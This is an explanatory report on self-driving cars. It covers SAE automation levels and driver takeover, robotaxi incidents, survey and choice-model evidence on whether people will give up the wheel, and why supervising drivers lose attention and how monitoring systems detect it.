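# Handing over the wheel: driver handover, trust and passenger preferences in self-driving cars

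## What a driver hands over, and to what kind of system

A self-driving car uses sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the driving. Some steer and brake on the motorway while the owner watches the road, and others carry passengers across a city with nobody in the front seats. In each case a person gives up control of a moving vehicle, whether for a moment, for a trip or permanently. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand when the person may hand over control, who acts when the car fails, and whose wishes the car follows while it is driving. Engineers and regulators usually classify cars on a scale of six automation levels, from 0 to 5, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014.

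### One trip in three cars

A commuter, for example, might travel each morning from a suburb to a downtown office, spending ten minutes on local streets, twenty on a motorway with roadworks near the end, and the rest in city traffic.

Her first car has Level 2 driver assistance. On the motorway she switches it on, and the car steers, brakes and accelerates. Hands-free versions let her rest her hands in her lap, but she has to keep her eyes on the road, and if anything goes wrong she has to act, sometimes without warning. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes such a moment on a test drive around San Francisco Bay. The car began an automatic lane change without detecting another car coming up fast on the left, and the tester had to grab the wheel.

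Her second car has a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic. While it runs, the car steers and monitors the road, so she answers her mail behind the wheel. The maker did not design the feature to handle roadworks, so as the car approaches the roadworks it gives her a takeover request, the signal that she must resume driving. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*, she may get at least a few seconds to prepare. If she does nothing, the car may only be able to stop in its own lane.

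For the third trip she orders a robotaxi, a Level 4 vehicle, and sits in the back. The car steers and monitors the road from door to door, and when something fails it has to reach a safe stop by itself. She has no part in the driving, though people elsewhere may. In remote assistance, staff send the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle. In remote driving, which descriptions of these services mention much less often, they would brake, steer and accelerate from a distance. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for the safety of automated vehicles, published guidance in August 2026 on training and assessing remote assistants.

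### The driving task and the six levels

The commuter hands over some part of the driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an early edition of the document that defines the levels of driving automation, excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the task. Even the robotaxi passenger keeps those decisions. *J3016* also separates the driving task from the fallback, which is the response to a failure or to leaving the conditions the system can handle. Level 3 exists because a system may be able to do all the driving but not cope with every breakdown of its own.

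The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September with plainer labels for the levels. In outline it divides the work like this:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Acting when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Car does one, person the other | Person | Person |
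| 2 | Car | Person | Person |
| 3 | Car, under defined conditions | Car | Person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Car, under defined conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

A system of Level 3 or higher is an automated driving system because it does the whole driving task while engaged. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

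Each level in the table applies to the feature in use at the time, not to the car, so the commuter's second car ran at Level 3 on the motorway and at Level 0 in her own street. The roles also follow from the design rather than from what people do. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is still the driver, and a negligent one. The levels do not rank systems by skill. Engadget's tester rode for nearly an hour through downtown San Francisco, past double-parked cars and jaywalkers, in a supervised Mercedes-Benz, and had to tap the accelerator only once. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) notes that the same company's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, reached only 95 km/h on German motorways after an upgrade. The lower-level system could take on harder streets because a person was there to catch its mistakes.

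### Operating conditions and what happens at their edge

Every system below Level 5 is designed for certain operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it can be used. The industry calls these its operational design domain. One feature may be meant for motorway traffic jams, another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE document, treats the level and the operating conditions together as the developer's promise to the public. The level alone is only half of that promise, because "Level 4" could describe a shuttle on a private campus or a taxi that crosses a whole city.

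The boundary can also move, or lie somewhere other than where the developer thought. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) recounts. In November California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three drove into a construction zone and, a day later, a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. The cars stayed at Level 4 throughout, but they could no longer offer some trips.

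A Level 3 car issues a takeover request when its operating conditions no longer hold or when the feature can no longer drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, notes that in rare mechanical failures the feature may issue no request, and the person has to take over anyway. SAE's list of duties, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, therefore requires the person to be receptive to evident failures as well as to requests. She may read her mail but may not fall asleep, because she would miss both the request and the shudder of a burst tyre.

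If nobody takes over, the last resort is the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car tries to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling over and stopping. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the car is guaranteed to manage this. SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) explained that a Level 3 car may sometimes detect a failure and pull onto the shoulder, but that its maker cannot guarantee it, since the failure might happen on a bridge that has no shoulder. At Level 4 the guarantee is part of the definition. It is less clear how safe the resulting state has to be, as a car that has stopped in a fast lane, for example, is an obstacle to other traffic.

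### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

Most of what matters to the person in the driver's seat changes between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "you are driving" when you use a feature of Level 2 or below, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, but from Level 3 up "you are not driving", even if you are in the driver's seat.

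The reason is that some failures produce no signal. A driver assistance system may fail to detect a stationary lorry, and it then cannot warn the driver, so the design relies on her to see it. A Level 3 design cannot rely on that because it allows her to look away, so the duty to detect hazards passes to the car all at once. She is still responsible for failures that the car signals or that are too obvious for her to miss, but not for those it fails to detect.

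A crash in China's Jiangxi Province in October 2025 shows the danger of treating the lower level as the higher one. A Changan car was on an expressway in assistance mode, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The car did not detect a broken-down semi-trailer in the lane, and the collision killed a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. If the car had been using a Level 3 system within its operating conditions, the system would have been responsible for detecting the trailer.

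For someone who cannot drive, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 surely matters more than the step from Level 2 to Level 3, since only at Level 4 does the last human duty end and a person who is asleep, drunk or unlicensed can travel alone. But when a driver mistakes Level 2 for Level 3, nobody is reliably watching the road, whereas a driver who mistakes Level 3 for Level 4 removes the backup while the car still monitors the road. Mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 is also easier, because hands-free driver assistance feels much like Level 3, and Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, sees a strong incentive for manufacturers to blur the difference between supervised and driverless systems.

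### Switching on, taking back and riding along

"Giving up control" is a loose phrase for three different acts, and evidence about one of them need not hold for the others.

A driver at the wheel chooses whether to switch the system on and can reverse that choice. Choosing takes some judgement, because on SAE's list the driver of a Level 3 car has to check that the vehicle is ready and decide whether the moment is suitable. That requires knowing roughly the limits of the system's operating conditions.

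Either the driver or the car can initiate a return to manual control. When Engadget's tester overrode the Mercedes-Benz on the motorway, the wheel didn't resist, but he often had to wait 10 to 20 seconds before he could let go again. Later, on a loop of about 45 minutes over the Bay Bridge, the car handed the steering back to him at least half a dozen times, and he found the hands-free feature more annoying than relaxing. He had been watching the road all along, whereas the commuter with her mail has to work out where she is before she can steer usefully.

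Riding with no controls to use is different again, because it doesn't matter whether the passenger can drive. By December 2026 Waymo was letting teenagers from the age of 13 order rides in eight cities on accounts linked to a parent's, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. These passengers cannot correct the car's driving, so they depend on the company, its software and its remote staff. Their main decision is whether to get in. A teenager who has never driven might do so without a thought, even though a driver who happily lets go of the wheel on the motorway might refuse.

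### Whose wishes the car follows

A self-driving car is aligned when it acts in line with the instructions, preferences and values of the people its driving affects, but these can conflict.

The occupant's instruction is what she has told the car to do: a destination, a set speed, a command to change lanes. Her preferences are how she would like it done, and she may never have put them into words. On the Californian motorway the Mercedes-Benz followed the tester's instruction by weaving through traffic, at times somewhat aggressively, to hold the speed he had chosen. Another occupant might have preferred a slower, calmer ride, and Mercedes-Benz is considering a kind of aggression slider so that people can express such preferences. The values of everyone affected include those of the cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers around the car, who would have no control over that setting.

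In December 2025 a substation fire cut the power in parts of San Francisco and the traffic lights went out. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead signal as a junction where everyone stops and goes in turn, but many of them stayed stopped, waiting for remote staff who had more requests than they could handle. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's research in city records. A passenger in that car would have instructed it to drive on by entering an address in the app, though she may well have preferred to sit still rather than cross a dark junction with no driver. The patient in the ambulance needed the car out of the way, in whatever direction. Standing still is the cautious choice for the people inside, but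 when the car blocks a street, other people bear the consequences.

### What was on the road in late 2026

In privately owned cars, automation in late 2026 almost always means driver assistance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 feature despite its name. A federal safety investigation into it covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, though not all of those vehicles' owners necessarily use the feature. Very few cars have Level 3 automation. S&P Global puts the price of the equipment at €6,000 to €7,000, for a feature that worked on few roads and often switched itself off. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both been pulling back from it.

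The number of driverless taxis, by contrast, is growing. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States together in 2025, more than double the number a year before. AFP cited the count in The Korea Herald in a report on the first global regulation for automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. Waymo alone had about 4,000 vehicles by October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. That would have meant doubling the fleet in ten weeks, so the plans deserve more caution than the count. Waymo operates in 15 markets and, earlier in the year, reported more than 500,000 paid rides per week.

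Tesla's driverless fleet is smaller and harder to measure. Texas Public Radio reported that the number of Tesla autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, but registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers.

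## Finding out whether people will give up the wheel

The number of robotaxi rides depends partly on how many cars the companies can put on the road and on whether people are willing to ride in them. Researchers started asking about that willingness in 2012, when almost nobody had been in a driverless car, so they had to use questionnaires. The more informative ones describe several ways of making a trip, with prices and travel times, and have the respondent pick one, rather than just asking for an opinion. Transport economists call such an answer a stated preference, as opposed to an observed choice, which is made with real money on a real trip.

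### Three ways to get to work

In *User preferences regarding autonomous vehicles*, Haboucha, Ishaq and Shiftan (2017) asked 721 people in Israel and North America to choose how they would travel in scenarios based on their own commutes. In every scenario, respondents could keep commuting in the regular car they already had, buy an autonomous car, or switch to a shared autonomous car from an on-demand fleet.

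Shiftan (2018), one of the three researchers, later presented what is evidently the same survey in a set of lecture slides, *Travel Behavior Implications and Modeling of Automated Vehicles*, which lists 720 respondents and 4,260 choices, about six per person. Respondents kept the regular car in 44% of the choices, bought the autonomous car in 32% and took the shared one in 24%.

The 44% averages two rather different populations. North Americans stayed with the regular car in 54% of their choices. Israelis did so in only 35%, slightly less often than they chose to buy an autonomous car. About half of the choices came from Israel, a mix that matches no actual market. With more North Americans in the sample, the average would have been higher.

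The figure is also a share of choices, not of people. Only 166 respondents, or 23%, chose the regular car every time. Most of the others switched between options as prices and other features changed, which suggests they were undecided.

The questionnaire also contained 30 statements about attitudes and habits, such as "I feel safer driving myself rather than others driving me". The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single score. They identified five attitudes: interest in technology, concern for the environment, enjoyment of driving, attitude to public transport, and a favourable view of autonomous cars.

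### From answers to probabilities

To find out what drove the choices, researchers fit a choice model. The model gives each option i a utility V_i, a number that adds up whatever makes the option attractive or unattractive to a given person: its price, the length of her commute, her attitudes, and a constant for everything the researchers did not measure. She is assumed to pick the option that is best for her, but because part of what matters to her is invisible to the researchers, they can only predict her choice as a probability. Under a standard assumption about the invisible part, the probability takes a simple form, known as the logit rule:

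P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options on offer.

In an invented example, the regular car has a utility of 0.5 and the two autonomous options have 0 each. The exponentials are 1.65, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.65, so the probability of choosing the regular car is 1.65/3.65, or 45%, compared with 27% for each autonomous option. If a city then raises parking charges, lowering the regular car's utility by 0.5, all three utilities are 0 and each option has a probability of one third. Adding the same amount to all three utilities would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between utilities matter.

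In this example both autonomous options gain equally from the parking charge, because the simple rule always divides what one option loses among the others in proportion to the shares they already had. Real people may not switch so evenly. Shiftan describes a test in which his team fitted a nested logit model, which allows some options to be closer substitutes than others. Grouping the two autonomous options together produced no significant result, but grouping the regular car with the privately owned autonomous car did. This means that people saw something in common between these two that the questionnaire had not measured. For these respondents, private ownership seems to have linked the options more strongly than automation did. A driver who gives up her regular car is then more likely to buy an autonomous one, and less likely to join a fleet, than the simple rule would predict.

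A second complication is that six answers from one person are not six independent pieces of evidence. Somebody who hates being driven will show it in all of them. Haboucha and colleagues therefore also used a logit kernel model, which lets people differ in ways that the researchers cannot see but that stay with a person from one answer to the next. In outline, the model computes how likely a person's whole series of answers would be if she had one particular set of tastes, does the same for many other possible sets, and averages the results according to how common each set is:

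P_n = ∫ L_n(β) f(β) dβ

Here β stands for a set of tastes, L_n(β) for the probability of person n's answers given those tastes, and f(β) for how common those tastes are in the population. Without this step, the researchers would treat the 4,260 choices as if each came from a different person, and would be far too sure of their results.

### Who moved and who did not

According to Haboucha and colleagues, the likely early adopters are young people, students, the more educated, and those who spend more time in vehicles. Shiftan looked at the 166 people who always chose the regular car. They were older, more often female, less educated and poorer than the rest, and less willing to let other people drive their cars. This reluctance suggests that some of them object to handing control to anyone, human or machine. They also answered the survey faster, perhaps because their minds were made up or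 because some of them were not reading the scenarios. It is impossible to tell which from the data.

The attitude scores affected choices in the model much more than age or education did. In the simple logit version on Shiftan's slides, going from the bottom to the top of the scale for a favourable view of autonomous cars adds 5.36 to the utility of both autonomous options. The same movement on the scale for interest in technology adds 0.55, and being a student adds 0.239. The first result is unsurprising, because the questionnaire included statements such as "Autonomous vehicles should play an important role in our mobility system", and people who agree with that can be expected to pick autonomous vehicles. The score is also of limited use to designers, who cannot tell from it where the favourable view comes from or how to bring it about.

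Respondents apparently minded paying extra for an autonomous car more than they welcomed a discount. Pricing the car above a regular one reduced its utility, with a coefficient of −0.806, while pricing it below increased its utility, with a coefficient of only 0.263. Trip cost showed the opposite pattern, though less strongly, with coefficients of −0.249 for a more expensive trip and 0.364 for a cheaper one. A maker that can choose might therefore do better to keep the purchase price near that of a regular car and recover the cost elsewhere, but the survey involved no real purchases, so it is weak evidence for a pricing policy.

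### Where the 75% comes from

The study's best-known finding is that only 75% of people would be willing to use the shared car even if it were free. Haboucha and colleagues do not explain in the abstract whether people gave this answer directly or the model produced the figure, though readers tend to assume people gave it.

The 75% cannot be the share of respondents who accepted the shared car in at least one scenario. Shiftan groups respondents by the options they chose at least once. Among North Americans, 5.4% chose only the shared car, 16.5% chose all three options, and three groups of 18.5%, 10.5% and 8.2% chose two of the three. Even if the two largest of these two-option groups both included the shared car, no more than 51% of North Americans ever chose it. The same calculation for Israel gives at most 70%.

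It could still come from a separate question, but it seems more likely to be a model prediction. The model includes a special term of 0.762 for a trip price of exactly zero. Researchers could estimate that term only if some scenarios offered free trips, and they could use it to predict what would happen if the whole service were free. The term multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.1, beyond the effect of the lower price, so people valued a free trip for more than the money it saved. A presenter's note on the slides also refers to an "aggregate forecast", though none of this proves that the figure is a prediction.

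If the figure is a prediction, the other 25% is the share of people the model expects to choose a regular car or a private autonomous one for commuting, not the share who said they would refuse a free ride. A woman who drives her own car to work, perhaps because the child seat is in it, may still be happy to take a robotaxi home from the airport.

### What other surveys found

*Modeling Cross-National Differences in Automated Vehicle Acceptance* (Etzioni, Hamadneh and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment, run in Cyprus, Hungary, Iceland, Montenegro, Slovenia and the United Kingdom between January and July 2020. Respondents each described a trip they made at least once a week, then chose six times between a regular car, a private automated car and a shared automated one for that trip. The software varied each option's duration around the respondent's own travel time, and its cost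 around a national figure based on taxi fares. The private automated car usually cost more than the regular one but was never slower, since it could save its owner the search for parking.

The researchers report that 70% of choices went to the conventional car and 30% to the automated one. That looks like much stronger resistance than the 44% of three years earlier. But they were interested only in the comparison between the two private cars, so they first removed 3,752 choices of the shared car. Putting those back, and treating the 2017 figures in the same two ways, brings the surveys much closer together:

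| Survey | Regular car | Private automated car | Shared automated car | Regular car, leaving out shared-car choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haboucha and colleagues | 44% | 32% | 24% | 58% |
| Etzioni and colleagues | about 48% | about 20% | about 32% | 70% |

The figures marked "about" assume that the 70:30 split also held before the researchers discarded incomplete questionnaires. On that assumption, the Europeans kept the regular car only slightly more often than the earlier respondents. The two groups differed more in which alternative they chose. The Europeans leaned towards the shared car, possibly because the study design usually made it the cheapest option in Europe. The two headline figures do not show that people turned against automation between 2017 and 2020.

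Removing the shared-car choices also affects another European result. Etzioni and colleagues found that 45% of respondents always chose the regular car and 9% always chose the automated one. A person who picked the regular car four times and the shared automated car twice would count among the 45%, although she accepted automation in a third of her answers.

Within the European sample, men, people under 60 and people with high incomes were more likely to choose the automated car. In the abstract the researchers add current car users to this list, but in their model car users were less likely to choose it (a coefficient of −0.47), and in the discussion they describe car users as more hesitant. Respondents in Slovenia chose the automated car in 37% of cases and those in Iceland in 22%, but the differences between countries are uncertain, and the British result is based on only 79 people. The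 researchers recruited through car clubs, engineers' organisations, transport operators and similar channels, and 72% of the respondents were men. Because men favoured automation more, a balanced sample would probably have shown less acceptance.

Measured characteristics explain only a small part of the differences between respondents. In the joint model, being a woman lowers the utility of the automated car by 0.65 and being over 59 lowers it by 1.38, while the unexplained variation between individuals in how they value each option has a standard deviation of more than 2. Two men of the same age and income could therefore differ more in their willingness to use an automated car than the average man and the average woman do. A company that chose its first customers by demographic profile would miss many willing people.

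Surveys that ask for opinions vary even more. *Literature review on surveys investigating the acceptance of automated vehicles* (Becker and Axhausen, 2017) compared 16 early surveys, which asked their questions in almost as many ways. In 2012, 37% of an American sample said they would "definitely" or "probably" buy a self-driving car. Two years later, 18% of a British sample regarded the technology as important. In Austin, Texas, 41% of respondents said they would use a shared autonomous car at least weekly at a dollar a mile, and in another survey 88% of Americans were worried. These results are compatible, because a person can be worried, consider the technology unimportant and still take a cheap ride once a week.

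What respondents know also affects their answers. Every survey in the review that recorded awareness of the technology found that it was associated with a more favourable opinion. The highest average willingness to pay for full automation, $7,253, came from a survey that first told respondents about several benefits and types of service. The lowest in the main group, a median above $3,000, came from one with a short introduction. The samples also differed, with one from Austin and the other from 109 countries, so the introductions explain at most part of the difference. It still helps to check what respondents had read just before answering when interpreting an acceptance figure.

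### Buying the car and giving up control

None of the figures so far fully measures willingness to give up the wheel, because respondents may choose an autonomous car for its self-parking or reject one for its price. When surveys ask about control more directly, people tend to want to keep some of it. In a 2015 American survey that Becker and Axhausen include, only 15.6% of respondents preferred full automation. Shiftan cites two European studies in which users preferred partial to full automation, as well as Howard and Dai's suggestion that drivers should be able to resume control at any moment if they are to trust the car.

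That preference is awkward for designers. Partial automation feels like giving up less control, but it leaves the person with the hardest job, monitoring a car that seldom requires intervention. People who ask for it may be thinking about being able to drive when they like and overlooking that they will sometimes have to take over.

Shiftan's model has a variable labelled "control of the AV", which raised the utility of both autonomous options by 0.259. When the model was fitted to each region separately, the variable was significant only for North Americans. It is unclear from the label whether the variable describes a feature of the car or a view held by the respondent, so it would be rash to base design decisions on it. The regional difference does suggest that control matters more in some markets than in others.

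Psychologists use the term locus of control for the extent to which a person believes she can control the events that affect her. Someone with a strong belief in her own control might refuse to be driven by a computer, or she might feel in control because she chose to switch the system on and can switch it off again. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme, whose French survey Becker and Axhausen review, tried to link traits including locus of control and a taste for sensation in driving to the intention to use a fully automated car. Sensation seekers were more inclined to use the car, which seems odd for people who like driving. The researchers could not tell whether adventure or novelty attracted them, and the appeal of novelty would presumably wear off.

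Willingness also depends on what kind of control people are asked to give up. Haboucha et al. and Etzioni et al. asked about fully self-driving cars, so their percentages do not apply to hands-free driver assistance or Level 3 motorway features.

### What a hypothetical answer leaves out

Respondents in a choice experiment do not pay for what they choose, and Etzioni and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the results in either direction. Their estimates of how much people would pay to save time may show such a bias. These estimates come from dividing the choice model's coefficient for travel time by the one for cost. In the joint European model that is 5.97/11.00, or €0.54 per minute, about €33 an hour. The researchers found their values higher than expected and thought the hypothetical scenarios might be responsible. If people spend imaginary money more freely than real money, the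 survey understates how much a high price would deter them.

Inexperience is a separate problem and probably a worse one. People choosing between two ordinary cars know what it is like to ride in them, but in 2017 or 2020 hardly any respondents knew what it was like to be driven by a computer, so they had to imagine it before they could judge it. Some may have imagined a perfect chauffeur and others the last crash they had read about. Their reluctance or enthusiasm may also rest on a wrong idea of how well the car drives. That is a matter of trust, and it calls for different remedies from those for a high price.

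Researchers have tried to give people an experience like riding in a self-driving car. Shiftan's slides, *Smart Transportation*, list virtual reality, games and simulators as possible ways to do this, and describe an experiment by Joan Walker and colleagues at Berkeley in which a chauffeur stands in for the computer. Walker's team planned to give car-owning households 40 hours of a chauffeur's time and to track by phone how they travelled with and without him. When the slides were written, the team was testing the method with five households. The experiment records real trips rather than survey answers, and it can show whether people who no longer have to drive make more journeys or send the car on errands. It cannot show whether they would let a machine drive, because the chauffeur is a human professional. A simulator can imitate a car driven by a machine, but it cannot reproduce the danger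 of being in one.

The surveys also left out how the car would drive. Etzioni and colleagues varied cost, travel time, and the number and sex of fellow passengers in the shared car. Shiftan's list of variables includes parking prices, errands and whether people store things in their car. Neither model includes following distance, braking or how boldly the car pulls out at a junction, although passengers have definite preferences about such things. A respondent who rejected "the autonomous car" may have been imagining a particular driving style, and might have accepted a gentler or brisker car. Shiftan also says the field still has to work out how to model the choice between letting the car decide and taking back control. A survey that records only which car people buy misses this choice, which they can make repeatedly after buying the car.

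What people would do in the car is also missing. Souche Le Corvec and Laroche (2021) examined this in a separate study of how people might use the time that automation frees in a private car. The answer affects adoption, because much of the supposed benefit of a self-driving car is not having to watch the road. An owner who keeps watching because she does not dare look away does not get that benefit.

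### What robotaxi rides add

By 2026 researchers could observe people riding in driverless cars as well as ask them to imagine it. Waymo's passengers were taking more than 500,000 paid rides a week with no driver in the car, which shows that some people will pay to ride in such a vehicle. *Consumer Preferences for Ride-Hailing* (2024) reports a choice experiment on automation, carpooling and electric vehicles, and concludes that there are major barriers to people's willingness to ride in such vehicles. These findings are compatible because a service with a few thousand cars can fill them from a small minority of a city's population. Barriers that stop most people would therefore not show up in its ridership for some time.

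The number of rides is a weak guide to the number of willing riders for other reasons too. Half a million rides a week might come from half a million people who each ride once, or from 50,000 who each ride ten times. The count includes people who tried the service once out of curiosity and people who chose it because it was the cheapest car in the app. It leaves out people who looked at the app and booked a human driver, and those who live where the service does not run.

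A low number of rides also does not prove that people are reluctant, because ridership depends on supply, price and regulation as well as willingness. Shiftan's slides from 2018 repeat a forecast that Waymo would provide a million rides a day by 2020. In 2026 the company was providing about a fourteenth of that, but its fleet of some 4,000 cars could not have provided a million rides a day even if enough people had wanted them.

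Robotaxi passengers also face a different choice from the people surveyed. Haboucha and colleagues asked car owners whether they would replace the car they commute in. Many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a taxi or bus, so they are not giving up driving. Neither is a 15-year-old riding on a parent's account. Ridership is therefore good evidence that people will let a computer drive them, but much weaker evidence that they will stop driving themselves.

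### Using the evidence in a design

A company can use an opinion survey to learn what people worry about and, if somebody repeats the same question with comparable samples, whether the worry is growing. Survey results are a poor basis for a sales forecast, because the range from 18% to 88% in the early surveys comes largely from differences in the questions.

Choice experiments measure trade-offs more reliably than overall demand. If respondents treat ten minutes of waiting as equivalent to a certain rise in the fare, that ratio may hold even when they exaggerate their overall enthusiasm, though the European values of time suggest that respondents can give money too little weight. The constant for the automated option is the least reliable part of the model, since it absorbs everything respondents imagined about a car they had never tried. The designer can correct it once data on real trips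 are available. Suppose an experiment predicts a 27% share for a shuttle, but a pilot service in the same district gets 10%. Lowering the constant by about 1.2 makes the model match the pilot, and the designer can then use the remaining coefficients to estimate the effect of a lower fare. The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the pilot resembles the full service, and a pilot that attracts mostly enthusiasts will leave the constant too high.

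Data from actual rides are the best evidence of demand for a particular service, at its prices and in its area. To learn how willing people are to ride in driverless cars, its operator would also have to look at people who saw the offer and declined, and at how many first-time passengers came back. It could repeat the ride-hailing experiment with real money by offering a randomly chosen group of customers a lower fare for the driverless car and seeing how many switch from a human driver.

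For a car that its owner can still drive, the corresponding evidence is how often she switches the system on, on which roads, and what happened just before she switched it off. Sales figures are no substitute, because a feature may come with the car and go unused. The car's log records that she took the wheel back, but not why. She may have seen a hazard, disliked the way the car was braking, or felt like driving. A short question after the trip could separate these cases, and she would be answering from experience.

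## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

A driver who switches on Level 2 assistance supervises the car instead of steering it. Decades before such cars went on sale, psychologists had reasons to doubt that supervising would be easier than steering, though most people would expect it to be.

### Why watching is harder than driving

Bainbridge (1983) made the best-known argument in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers in those plants automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the operator with the rest, which mostly meant watching the machinery and stepping in when it failed. They installed the machinery because it did the job better than a person, yet they relied on a person to check that it was doing the job properly.

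People are bad at this kind of checking. Bainbridge, citing experiments by Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Mackworth's subjects had watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Psychologists call the gradual loss of attention in such tasks the vigilance decrement. The half-hour limit was not measured on drivers, and a motorway offers more to look at than a dial. But the car's errors, which the driver is there to catch, are as rare as the double steps.

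An operator who only watches also knows less about what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver builds up the same kind of knowledge in less time. When she is steering, she has probably noticed a van in her mirror because she might need to move into its lane. She has less reason to notice it when the car steers, and this loss of situation awareness slows her down when she has to take over. Her skills may also fade with disuse, even though the situations that require her are likely to be harder than average.

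Complacency differs from a vigilance decrement, in which the driver is trying to pay attention and failing. A complacent driver has stopped trying because, after hundreds of uneventful trips, she expects nothing to happen. A rest break, which may help with a vigilance decrement, will do little for complacency. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving Level 2 systems, similarly warns that the better the system, the less drivers are likely to supervise it.

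Making a car more reliable can fail to make it safer if its driver becomes less attentive. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 km and its driver misses 1% of them, so one gets through. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, which leaves 10 errors over the same distance. If the driver now misses 10% of them, one still gets through, and she is no safer than before. If she misses 20%, two get through, and she is less safe than she was in the original car.

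### A month with driver assistance

Two field trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, followed drivers as they got used to Level 2 systems. In the first, which the institute reported with MIT's AgeLab in 2020, 20 people in Massachusetts borrowed cars for four weeks while cameras recorded them. Ten of them had a Volvo that could steer as well as control its speed. By the end of the month, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they took both hands off about 12 times as often as in manual driving.

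A driver can still watch the road with her hands in her lap, so the twelvefold figure is less worrying than it sounds. The growth over the month is more worrying, but data from ten people in one model of car aren't enough to estimate how large the effect is among drivers in general.

In the second trial, from 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered more than 19,000 km with its Autopilot assistance on. The car gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds, and fewer warnings escalated over the month. This decline could mean they had become more attentive, or merely that they had learnt how inattentive they could be before a warning escalated. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

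### Torque, gaze and eyelids

Bainbridge's answer to the vigilance problem was to use an automatic alarm to detect rare faults. A car cannot warn of a hazard it has failed to detect, so manufacturers instead use an alarm that goes off when the driver stops watching.

The oldest method measures torque, the small twisting force a hand exerts on the steering wheel. In the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise system, the first visual alert appears after 15 seconds without torque. The sensor detects only force on the wheel, so it can't distinguish an attentive driver from one who is holding the wheel while reading a message. A hand resting on the rim, or any other steady load, may also produce enough force to register. The sensor can also miss hands that are holding the wheel lightly on a straight road, which probably explains why half of the warnings in the Tesla trial went to people who were touching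 it. A driver who gets many such warnings learns to tug at the wheel without thinking. Bainbridge described the same habit among plant operators, whose managers made them keep a log so that they would watch the instruments, but who wrote down the numbers without noticing what they were.

Cameras come closer to measuring attention. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head position, and software works out which zone she is looking at, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell. Ford's system counts her as attentive only when she is looking at the windscreen, and alerts her after she has looked elsewhere for five continuous seconds.

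Two crashes in early 2024 showed the weakness of that rule. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes one in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each. After each look he glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less, for a total of one second. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

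Any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer in Ford's system. A driver could therefore look away for just under five seconds, glance up for a fifth of a second and look down again, and so spend about 96% of a trip not watching the road. The NTSB recommended that Ford count short distractions that add up over time.

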